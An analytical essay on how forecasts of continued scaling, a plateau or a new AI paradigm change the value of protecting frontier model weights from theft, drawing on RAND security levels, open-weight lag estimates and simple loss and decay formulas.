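# How forecasts of a new AI paradigm change the value of protecting frontier model weights

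## Model weights, theft and what counts as a new paradigm

An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file and enough computer chips can run the model and alter it. Companies that build frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time) therefore spend money and research time on protecting their weights from theft, while other developers publish theirs for anyone to download. The value of secrecy depends partly on how the technology is expected to develop. Today's leading systems share a recipe, in which developers train very large neural networks of the transformer type at enormous scale. How quickly a stolen model becomes outdated depends on whether that recipe keeps improving, stalls, or is overtaken by something else.

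### What is in the file

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are mostly the multipliers. They start out random. In training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, a program compares the prediction with the real text, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments, then train the network further on tasks where success is rewarded. The final weights are the product of everything the developers paid for, including chip time, data and engineers' judgement.

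The weights of a frontier model are expensive to produce but easy to store. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which fits on a consumer drive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in the terabyte range and gave reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Frontier training runs have grown since. A rival who wants to reproduce such a model needs the computing power, data and techniques to train it, but a thief does not. RAND counted only two prerequisites for abusing stolen weights. The thief needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

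A data-centre chip has at most a few hundred gigabytes of memory, so running one copy of a two-terabyte model takes about ten chips and engineers who can split the model across them. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access, because a state such as Russia lacks both the chips and the economies of scale to undercut OpenAI. But a thief can lightly retrain the model to remove its refusals, then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development with no developer monitoring the requests.

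A thief also learns fairly little from the weights about how to build the next model. Banerjee thinks they reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents, in which case the thief could get trade secrets by asking it. (A commenter under the post doubted that frontier companies put such material in their training data.) So a thief without the training code, the data or the staff has one very good model, as it was on the day of the theft. The thief can adapt it but will struggle to build a successor, unless the model can do much of the research itself.

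### Four ways ability spreads

Theft gives the whole model to one recipient, and a state that steals a model has reason to keep quiet about it. Banerjee expects that publishing the model would harm the state diplomatically, and points out that a developer could recognise its own model by planting a secret trigger phrase in advance. Once a model is openly released, everyone can have it, and, as RAND observed, guarding any particular copy then has no value.

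Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It reproduces some of the stronger model's ability without copying its weights, though it still requires chips and a training team. RAND included such "mimicry" in its study of weight theft, but securing the weights does little to stop it, because the developer sells the outputs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, a threat report Anthropic published in September 2026 named Moonshot and DeepSeek among Chinese laboratories accused of copying its models.

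Algorithmic insights are techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, whichever model they are used in. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on protecting AI data centres, called them much harder to secure than weights because a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. RAND made a similar point about architectures, which an engineer can memorise and which many more employees need to know. RAND published a separate report on algorithmic insights in 2026.

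Developers cannot undo distillation or a leak of their weights. They can cut distillation short by closing the accounts used for it, though the copier keeps the outputs already collected and any model trained on them. Someone who copies the weights has the complete model, so the developer cannot limit the loss in the same way. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a model from Meta and one from the French company Mistral.

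Unauthorized access to a model differs from theft of its weights because the developer can cut off access but can't disable a stolen copy. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The model had been accessible for roughly two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody took any weights.

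### How well the companies guard their weights

The usual measure of model-weight security is a five-level scale that RAND developed in 2024 from interviews with about thirty experts. Each level describes the attackers a system can probably withstand. Security Level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs, SL2 covers most opportunistic efforts by professionals, and SL3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, the kind they run more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations that are top priorities for the most capable states, and RAND judged in 2024 that achieving it was "currently not possible". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to specify what SL5 would require.

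Companies seldom rate themselves on this scale, so their position on it has to be inferred. Anthropic uses its own scale. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as of October 2026, it says that its most powerful models have "ASL-3" protections and that it hopes and expects to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The word "most" leaves open whether this includes the strongest states, and the company adds that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It has set July 2027 as the target for a major hardening of its systems. Version 3 of its safety policy mentions SL4, but according to Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the mention is part of a recommendation to the industry, so it does not show that Anthropic has reached that level.

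Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push that began in April, after staff concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Among other things, Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that training of the next model would be delayed by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure its weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

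Google DeepMind uses RAND's terms. Its April 2026 rules set a standard of "Security Level 2+" for models that could do severe harm through misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, describes this as SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The standard applies to models that reach certain abilities, so Google's actual defences may be better. OpenAI does not name a security level. It promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its Astra model in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the top category of OpenAI's scale for hacking ability. When OpenAI released the model in September, it confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had reached that category.

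Two outside estimates are consistent with what the companies publish. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put them at broadly SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place. Neither estimate rests on an audit, and the companies have good reasons to keep the details private. If the estimates are right, the leading developers can probably keep out criminals but probably couldn't keep out a major state that made their weights a priority.

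### Degrees of paradigm change

People use "new paradigm" for anything from a training trick to the complete replacement of neural networks. The paradigm that matters for protecting weights is the shared method of building the leading systems. Changes to that method vary in degree, and a useful way to distinguish them is by what old weights can still be used for afterwards.

Reasoning training, which OpenAI brought to wide attention with its o1 model in September 2024, is a refinement within the transformer paradigm. The developer gives an existing language model problems whose answers a program can check, then reinforces the reasoning that leads to correct answers, without changing the network's architecture. Someone who had stolen a good language model the year before would have lost little from this discovery, and might well have gained, because the new technique could be applied to the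 stolen weights.

A new architecture within deep learning is a bigger change. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. Developers would still train such a network with the same algorithm and data, on much the same chips, but they could not simply load a transformer's weights into it. They could still train the new network to imitate the old model, a method called distillation, and perhaps reuse some of the old model's parts.

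The largest change would be a different learning method. Such a system might learn continuously, as an animal does, with each connection adjusting to the activity of its neighbours and no separate training run. Its weights would keep changing, so a copy would record them only at one moment. Researchers have experimented with small networks of this kind for decades, but no leading system of 2026 works this way. Today's weights might be useful for tutoring such a system or writing its code, but it is hard to see what else they would contribute.

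The borders are blurry. Some networks mix transformer layers with Mamba-like ones, and reasonable people could file these under either heading.

Three forecasts follow from this. The first, continuity, is that the leading systems keep improving by scaling and refining today's recipe, including through reasoning training. The second, plateau, is that the recipe stops improving much and nothing replaces it for some time, so that ten times the computing power produces a model hardly better than the last. The third, displacement, is that a different architecture or learning method overtakes the recipe. A new design that never catches up with the leading transformers doesn't count as displacement. The forecasts can come true one after another, say a few years of continuity, then a plateau, then displacement, so a useful forecast includes dates.

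Amodei holds the continuity view. In an essay excerpted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he writes that behind the recurrent talk of walls and breakthroughs there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". Lockwood shrewdly comments that this reinterprets scaling laws (the regularities by which models improve with size, data and computing power) much as people reinterpreted Moore's law about computer chips so that it would survive. If every successful new method counts as more of the same, the continuity view can hardly be proved wrong. Asking what happens to the old weights partly guards against this, because ability could rise smoothly even through a change of architecture that made every earlier file obsolete.

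### Marginal value

The value of protecting a model is easy to overstate, because the natural thing to multiply is the chance of theft by the whole damage a thief could do. Some of that damage may be possible anyway. The marginal value of protection is what one more unit of it, for one model, is worth given everything the thief could obtain elsewhere. In symbols, if extra effort lowers the probability of theft from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the loss when the thief holds the model is $L$, and the loss when the thief makes do with the best substitute is $L_s$, then the effort is worth

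$$(p_0 - p_1)(L - L_s).$$

An example with invented numbers shows how much the second bracket matters. Suppose a security effort cuts the chance of theft over a year from 20% to 15%, and the loss from theft is $10 billion. The effort is worth $500 million if the thief has no substitute, but $100 million if an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) would let the same thief do $8 billion of the damage. Banerjee uses this reasoning to doubt that stolen weights would sell for much when open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. That lag varies by field and over time.

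The substitute may also be a rival company's less protected model, so one company's security is worth more when the other's is better. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, a thief would accept either, and the two theft attempts succeed or fail independently. If the other company has a 90% chance of losing its weights, cutting one's own risk from 20% to 15% lowers the thief's overall chance of success from 92% to 91.5%. If the other company's risk is 10%, the same cut lowers it from 28% to 23.5%, a reduction nine times as large.

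Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that some measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. It also lets Google accept its security as adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. That rule is sensible for one company, but if every company adopts it, each can cite the others' security to justify its own, and none has to improve first.

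The substitute matters least for models that nobody outside the company can use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such model, an exploratory version that Anthropic told Axios it never intended to release. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased frontier model if it speeds up AI research, because a lagging country could use it in its own programme. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies strengthen defences for internal models first, including the versions without safeguards that they keep for testing.

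Securing model weights can also help prevent sabotage. Thiergart argues that security would still matter even if China caught up and had nothing left to steal, because close rivals would have more reason to sabotage each other's models, and a developer hit at the wrong moment might never recover its position. Measures against copying weights often protect against tampering with them too. An estimate of security's value that counts only stolen ability will therefore be too low, especially where good substitutes have pushed the value of the stolen weights towards zero.

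## How a forecast enters the value of protection

The formula for marginal value, $(p_0 - p_1)(L - L_s)$, represents the extra loss from a theft as one number. Judging what a forecast changes requires separating the parts of that loss, because they fade at very different speeds. If a thief can use the stolen model to help people make weapons, the added danger lasts until those people can get the same help elsewhere. A rival that steals a good product has an advantage only until better products come out. Know-how stolen along with the weights may still be useful two models later.

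### Three losses and a cost

Let $T$ be the threshold harm, meaning damage that becomes possible once a model passes a fixed level of ability, however good later models are. Let $C$ be the competitive loss, which a developer or its country suffers because a rival now has a model as good as its own. Let $S$ be the head start that the theft gives the thief on later systems, and $K$ the cost of protection in money and slower research. A security measure is then worth

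$$(p_0 - p_1)(T + C + S) - K.$$

As before, each loss includes only what the theft adds. If the thief later uses stolen know-how to build a dangerous model, the damage from that model belongs only under $S$, so that it isn't counted twice.

How much a theft adds depends largely on the exclusive window, the time between the theft and the date when the thief would have had an equally capable model anyway. The three forecasts affect this window and the other factors differently.

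| | Continuity | Plateau | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold harm | Short window, but new models pass more danger levels | Longer window if followers slow down; fewer danger levels passed | Window may lengthen or shorten |
| Competitive loss | Fades within months | Fades slowly | May end early |
| Head start | Carries over to the next model | Lasts longer, but there is less progress to gain | Shrinks to whatever know-how still applies |
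| Cost in research time | High, because rivals keep gaining | Lower | Depends on who masters the new method first |

A forecast can also change the chance of theft. An intelligence service that expects transformers to be obsolete in two years has less reason to make stealing a transformer's weights a top priority. The leading developers probably can't keep out a major state that makes this a priority, so the attacker's forecast may matter as much as the defender's. The calculations below ignore this effect and hold $p_0 - p_1$ fixed.

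### Damage from a model that others have surpassed

Leading models rarely stay in front for long. Whether this makes a stolen model less valuable depends on what the attacker wants, Sella Nevo said in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo directs RAND's Meselson Center and co-wrote RAND's study of weight theft. He said that being surpassed does matter when countries are competing to have the most capable models, though a theft might still give the attacker "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise". Nevo worried more about misuse. If tests show that a model can help someone do something terrible, the thief can still use it for that after the same company releases a better model a few months later.

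In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner makes much the same division by asking what a government could hope to control. A government that wants to follow progress towards the most advanced AI has a "frontier target", and can watch the few systems that need the most computing power. A government that wants to stop novices from hacking the power grid has a "fixed-capability target", but the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. Toner writes that a task which once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to an imaginary world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

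The weights therefore lose competitive value faster when the leading companies advance faster, and Nevo's answer concerns those companies. But the theft stops adding to the danger once the thief could download or train an equally dangerous model instead, which depends on how fast the followers advance. If an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability came out a month after the theft, keeping the stolen one secret would have delayed the danger by only a month.

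Followers have already caught up on some abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 report on the model GLM 5.3 in its collection of findings, *Open-weight models*. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, after the fixes were public but before users had them. Anyone who can download such a model has that ability, so protecting the weights of a more capable model no longer prevents that particular harm.

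Better models can still reduce threshold harm by helping defenders. Toner has heard people argue that the frontier is what counts, because GPT-6-level defence could stop GPT-5-level hacking. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases. It probably works best for software, where defenders can install a fix within days. A model might design a vaccine just as quickly, but somebody would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

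### How long the thief stays ahead

Suppose the developers of the best alternative available to a thief need three months at today's pace to match the stolen model. Under continuity, the window is three months. If a plateau cuts those developers' speed to a third, the same gap takes nine months to close, so the thief has the model's ability exclusively for three times as long. If that ability causes an expected $1 billion of damage a year, threshold harm rises from $250 million to $750 million.

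But the models that companies train during a plateau would be weaker than those they would have trained under continuity. Suppose the dangerous level is six months of ordinary progress beyond today's best model, and a thief steals the best model a year from now. Under continuity, the stolen model has passed that level and the thief has three months to exploit it. If the leading companies have slowed to a third of their ordinary pace, their best model has made only four months' worth of progress and hasn't reached the dangerous level. When nobody knows where that level is, the two effects can cancel out. Tripling the window adds nothing if the plateau also cuts the chance that the model has passed the dangerous level to a third of what it was.

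That offset does not apply to abilities that models already have. If a plateau began tomorrow, OpenAI's Astra would still be as good at hacking as it is now. For a model that is already dangerous, slower followers mean more threshold harm.

Whether a plateau would slow the followers depends on its cause. If the current recipe stops producing gains only at the leaders' level, followers can keep improving at full speed until they get there, and the window stays at three months. A plateau would slow them if it came from a shortage of new techniques, because techniques are a large part of how followers catch up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's report on protecting know-how, cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight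 months. At that rate, a follower with a quarter of the necessary computing power waits 16 months. If techniques improve at a third of that rate, it waits four years, unless it buys more chips or trains on the leading model's outputs. Followers can do both, so a cut to a third of their speed is towards the pessimistic end.

The measured gap between open and closed models gives a rough estimate of the window's length, since any thief could download an open model instead of stealing a closed one. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap in hacking ability appears to be somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated it at four to seven months, down from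 six to ten through most of 2025.

The estimate of threshold harm also depends on the choice of benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose data developers cannot see. The private figure is probably the better guide, because a thief planning an attack needs a model that can handle unfamiliar problems. Using it instead of the public figure nearly doubles the estimate.

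These gaps need adjusting before they can serve as windows. They start at a model's release, so a thief who steals the model two months before release gains those two months as well, while one who steals it three months after release has missed most of a four-month lead. The gaps also describe the past, since they measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have reached now. They predict the next window only if the followers keep up their pace, which the forecasts disagree about. Either way, Nevo's "years of advantage" now looks too long for the ability of a released model alone. It could still be right if the theft also speeds up the thief's work on later models.

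Defenders can cut the harm short before the window closes. Toner calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its general spread an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping infrastructure companies rework their security. A theft ends the buffer early for one recipient. Suppose that the ability does damage at a yearly rate $a$, that the window is $w$ years, and that defenders finish preparing $b$ years after the theft, which stops the damage. If $b$ is longer than $w$, the thief would have begun doing damage at the end of the window anyway, and the theft adds only the damage done before then. If $b$ is shorter, the damage stops at $b$. So

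$$T = a \times \min(w, b).$$

With six months of preparation, the plateau in the example doubles threshold harm instead of tripling it, because the last three of the nine months don't help the thief.

The same formula helps with a dispute about whether a few months' delay is worth having. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* puts the gap between frontier and publicly available abilities at a few months at most, and concludes that resilience is the urgent priority. That argument is strong for defences that take years to build, because protection would postpone the damage by only a few months. It is weaker for software. An article in Lawfare argues that restricting access to frontier models lets defenders triage and fix vulnerabilities and distribute patches before attackers get the same ability, and a few months may be enough for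 much of that work. The Knight paper also counts access through the frontier companies' own services as public. For misuse, this understates the gap, because a company can cut off a customer but can't cut off someone who has stolen the weights.

### How fast competitive value runs out

Competitive loss fades as the stolen model falls behind. Let $V$ be the yearly rate of loss just after the theft, and suppose that it decays at a constant rate $d$, so that after $t$ years it has fallen to $Ve^{-dt}$. Over all future time the losses add up to $V/d$. Displacement brings a chance that they stop early. Its hazard rate $h$ is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. If $h$ is constant, the old paradigm survives to time $t$ with probability $e^{-ht}$, and the expected total is

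$$\int_0^\infty V e^{-dt} e^{-ht}\,dt = \frac{V}{d+h}.$$

The hazard makes later losses count for less, just as an interest rate would. It reduces the total by the fraction $h/(d+h)$ compared with a world in which displacement never comes.

The calculation below is new and simple, and only its inputs come from published work. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates $d$ at 3.2 a year for a single version of a model, and at 0.5 to 0.7 for the capability that a developer carries into its next versions. The calculation uses the middle of that range, 0.6, for know-how. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a 25% chance that an advance as big as the transformer comes within three years. If every such advance displaced today's recipe, the hazard would be $h = -\ln(0.75)/3 \approx 0.096$ a year. For contrast,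 $h = 1$ represents imminent displacement, with an average wait of one year.

The table gives each total as the number of months it would take to reach that amount if the rate of loss stayed at its initial level.

| | No displacement | 25% chance in three years ($h \approx 0.096$) | Average wait of one year ($h = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's weights ($d = 3.2$) | 3.8 months | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |
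| Know-how ($d = 0.6$) | 20 months | 17 months | 7.5 months |

A 25% chance of displacement within three years lowers the value of protecting the weights by only about 3%, and even the extreme forecast lowers it by only 24%. The same forecasts lower the value of protecting know-how by 14% and 63%. The weights lose their competitive value so quickly that displacement will probably come too late to matter. At a decay rate of 3.2 a year, the rate at which they provide value falls by 96% in the first year, whatever happens to the paradigm. A company therefore has good reason to consider how long transformers will last when deciding how heavily to guard its techniques, but the answer makes little difference for the weights of a model it released last month.

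The results depend more on treating displacement as a total loss than on assuming a constant hazard. Treating it as total overstates the loss, since an old model can still help train a new network by distillation. If displacement destroyed only half the remaining value, every fall would be half as large. The reasoning behind the 25% figure implies a hazard that starts at about 0.11 a year and declines slowly, but using that instead of a constant 0.096 still gives roughly 3% and 14%.

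The decay rate matters more. The rate of 3.2 describes a model's share of revenue, which is a fair measure of its competitive position, but in a growing market a model's dollar revenue falls more slowly than its share. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, given the growth of the largest developers, a typical frontier version's revenue would fall by 67 to 78% in a year, which corresponds to a $d$ of 1.1 to 1.5. At a $d$ of 1.3, the two forecasts lower the value of the weights by 7% and 43%. The weights are still less exposed than know-how, but by a smaller margin, so a company that cares mainly about dollars should give the paradigm somewhat more attention.

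The exclusive window pushes the other way. The sum runs over all future time, as if the thief could never have obtained an equal model honestly. If the thief would have had one after $w$ years anyway, the theft is to blame only for the losses until then:

$$C = \frac{V}{d+h}\left(1 - e^{-(d+h)w}\right).$$

With $d = 3.2$ and a three-month window, this comes to 55% of the lifetime total when there is no displacement. The two displacement forecasts now reduce the three-month figure by only 1% and 10%, because a new paradigm would have to arrive within three months to have any effect.

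### A slower race makes old weights last

A plateau affects the value of the weights much more than displacement does, because it changes $d$ itself. Zhang and colleagues estimate a model in which a version loses share at a rate equal to the sensitivity of demand to capability (how readily buyers move to a better model) multiplied by the growth of its rivals' capability. The stolen model doesn't get worse, so it loses share only because of what others release. If rivals improve at a third of today's speed, $d$ falls from 3.2 to about 1.07, and the lifetime value of the stolen weights triples, from just under four months of value at the initial rate to just over eleven.

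If rivals and followers both slow down by a factor of three, every month of the old race takes three months, so threshold harm and competitive loss both triple, at least until defences catch up. Someone who expects a plateau should therefore want to protect today's best model more heavily. The intuition that weights matter less if AI is about to disappoint applies better to future models, which would be less capable than people now expect.

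Displacement also destroys more value when decay is slower. At a $d$ of 1.07, the lifetime value of the weights is 8% and 48% lower under the two displacement forecasts, compared with 3% and 24% with the earlier, faster decay. The date of the new paradigm therefore matters most for an existing file when progress plateaus before displacement. If progress stopped altogether, $d$ would approach zero, and in the formula only displacement would end the file's value, after about ten years on average at $h = 0.096$. In practice, followers would have closed the gap long before then.

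### Know-how that leaves with the file

A calculation about weights should include know-how because the same defences often protect both. Banerjee thinks that an attacker able to steal a model's weights has probably stolen many of the developer's algorithmic secrets too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues hold that a company that wants to protect its techniques must first protect the models that embody them, then add further measures. Better weight security therefore also helps protect $S$, which lasts longer than $C$ and is more exposed to a change of paradigm.

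They also explain why weights and techniques lose value at such different rates. A weight file gives the thief "immediate, deployable capability", while a technique gives a "generative advantage" that can carry across several generations of models. Their example is training a model on human ratings of its answers. Someone who had obtained this technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they later trained. A technique is of little direct use to a group without chips, data and engineers, though the group could sell it to someone who has them.

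So $S$ can be close to zero for a criminal gang and larger than $C$ for a state with its own AI programme. The same displacement forecast would hardly change the value of keeping a file from the gang, because the gang poses almost no threat other than threshold harm. The forecast could remove much of the value of keeping the file from the state, if the stolen techniques worked only with the old recipe.

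### When a new method changes the window

A stolen model remains just as dangerous after a better architecture displaces it. A transformer that could guide an attack on a power grid could still do so. The new architecture affects threshold harm by changing when the thief could have had the same ability without stealing anything, and that date could move earlier or later.

The window lengthens if followers abandon the old method before they master the new one. Suppose the leading companies switch to a new learning method, and the open-weight developers, who are three months behind, drop their half-finished transformers to pursue it. If they need a year to match the stolen model with the new method, the window grows from three months to twelve. During that year, nobody is trying to reproduce the thief's new ability with transformers, and few can reproduce it with the new method.

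It shortens if the new method spreads quickly, as reasoning training did. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model only four months after OpenAI's o1, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was at its smallest around then. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of a reasoning model as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. But reasoning training only refined existing models. A new architecture would require training from scratch, and outsiders might learn little about it from watching the finished system.

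Computing power may decide which of these happens. Astral Codex Ten points out that five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and attributes most of that time to scaling up, which the leading companies have now done. Any of them willing to commit to a new method could quickly give it enough computing power to train very large models. That argument holds for companies with large data centres. A follower with far fewer chips could learn of the method on the same day and still need much longer to use it, unless the method needed much less computing power. The window would then shrink for a thief whose government has large data centres, and could grow for one who has to wait for somebody else to publish a model.

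### What a forecast does to the bill

Protection also has to be worth its cost. A standard result in the economics of information security is that, under fairly broad assumptions about how spending lowers risk, an organisation should spend no more on extra protection than $1/e$, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without it. With a 20% chance of theft and losses of $1 billion, the ceiling is $74 million. If a plateau tripled the losses, the ceiling would triple to $222 million. The 3% change from the displacement forecast would be too small to affect a real budget. A company's own ceiling will tend to be too low for society because, although the company bears most of the competitive loss, most of the threshold harm falls on the public.

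Spending on security is easier to measure than the delays it can cause to research. Those delays lose a developer more revenue when rivals are moving fast. A developer whose release slips by a month sells its old model for another month, and at a decay rate of 3.2 a year that model loses up to 23% of its revenue share in that time. With rivals at a third of their present speed, the loss would be about 8.5%. So a plateau that made today's weights more worth guarding would also reduce the revenue lost to delays. Under continuity, developers are most tempted to skip measures that take time, even though their next models are the ones most likely to pass new danger levels.

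## How likely a change of paradigm is

The 25% chance that something displaces the transformer within three years comes from a rule of thumb about how long things last. Other forecasters survey experts, extend recent trends or look at betting odds. Their forecasts differ, partly because they answer different questions. Someone can believe that transformers will never match people at everything and still expect them to lead for another ten years. The forecast that matters for protecting model weights is when transformers will lose that lead.

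### Counting from past changes

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, got the figure in May 2026 from Lindy's law, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. One way to derive the law is to suppose that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the transformer's reign. If the reign has lasted $t$ years so far, it will last at least $s$ more only if today falls in the first $t/(t+s)$ of it. So

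$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

Transformers date from 2017, so $t = 9$. The formula gives them a 25% chance of being replaced within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning from 2010, which gives it a 25% chance of being replaced within a little over five years and a 50% chance within sixteen. The formula has a very long tail, with a 10% chance that transformers lead for at least another 81 years.

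The table applies the formula to four entries on Alexander's list of landmarks.

| Method | Began | Replaced within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 2024 | 33% | 60% | 83% |
| Transformers | 2017 | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 6% | 16% | 38% |
| Multi-layer networks | 1967 | 2% | 5% | 14% |

The choice of row affects the result far more than anything else in the calculation. The transformer row is the right one for stolen weights, because a thief could still use them after someone improved on reasoning training. A simple count of past changes gives similar numbers, though a sample of one or two is weak evidence. Of the landmarks Alexander lists after 2010, only the transformer made older weights useless. One such change in 16 years implies a 17% chance of another within three years, or 31% if deep learning counts as a second.

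Alexander thinks the next paradigm will arrive sooner than Lindy's law predicts. Discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones, but the field also attracts more researchers. In his view these effects usually cancel out, so the time between advances stays about constant. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace, and AI systems will soon add to the research effort. Applying Lindy's law to research effort instead of years shows roughly how much this could matter. If effort has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and continues to, the next three years will bring nearly as much as the past nine, and the chance that transformers are replaced in those three years rises from 25% to 47%. But this calculation ignores that discoveries get harder, and it counts everyone who tunes transformers as someone looking for their successor.

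The chance also needs a downward correction, because Alexander's dates are dates of invention. If a successor needs a year of scaling up before it leads, it has to appear within two years to lead within three, and the chance falls to 18%. This correction is unnecessary if someone has already published the successor but nobody has scaled it up.

### Where a successor would start

Companies have little reason to look for a new paradigm while the current one works. Alexander argues that when an old paradigm stopped turning scale into results efficiently, a new one let scaling continue. If transformers reach that point, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have. He then expects progress to resume where it left off, at the same rate.

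A plateau that short would hardly lengthen a thief's exclusive window. But on Alexander's own list, 43 years separate the first multi-layer networks from modern deep learning. In that time AI went through several "winters", slumps that followed over-promising, according to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Alexander could answer that the old networks needed faster chips, which companies now own in huge numbers. That answer works if the successor is an existing idea that only needs scale, but not if nobody has had the idea yet.

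The incentive Alexander describes also makes the displacement forecast depend on the plateau forecast. Suppose scaling has a 10% chance of stalling each year, and a successor has a 4% chance each year of taking over while scaling still brings gains and a 40% chance once it has stalled. The probability of displacement within three years is then about 20%, and half of that probability comes from cases where scaling stalls first. In those cases, today's weights would become more valuable because rivals had slowed down, then lose their value when the new method took over.

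Small laboratories have more reason to gamble on something new, and people who follow them can expect too much. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, written in mid-2025, gave about a 75% chance that a new kind of model would match GPT-4's language ability before February 2026, be at most a tenth of its size, and not build on a trained transformer. The most promising candidate was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had done strikingly well on visual puzzles with only 27 million weights. Commenters pointed out that it had shown no ability with language and that such a small file could hold very little knowledge of the world. One of them opened a betting market on a similar question, which stood at 9 to 12%. No such model had appeared by February. Another commenter thought many new designs could compete with transformers if someone invested in them, but that this wasn't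 worth the risk "while the transformer gold-mine is still open".

### What the sceptics think is missing

Critics of the current approach to AI disagree about what it lacks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods, describe "paradigm shift advocates" who accept deep learning as a foundation but think it needs more than scale. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best known. He argues that a system that produces one token at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence because it has no model of how the world works, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan. His alternative learns by observation to predict an abstract description of what comes next, instead of the next token. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years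 if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts deep learning itself. As Alexander summarises the two positions, LeCun thinks the first human-level systems may well use deep learning but not language models, while Marcus expects them to combine insights from deep learning with something else. The difference would matter to a thief, because a stolen language model might still be used as one component of the kind of hybrid Marcus expects, whereas LeCun's design would have to be trained from scratch.

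Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, goes further than either. In *Foom & Doom 1* he writes that language models will not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". He describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution changed it little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people used that one design to invent farming, science and computers, none of which it evolved to do. Byrnes concludes that a learning method capable of all this exists. He thinks it is fairly simple, and nobody yet knows how it works.

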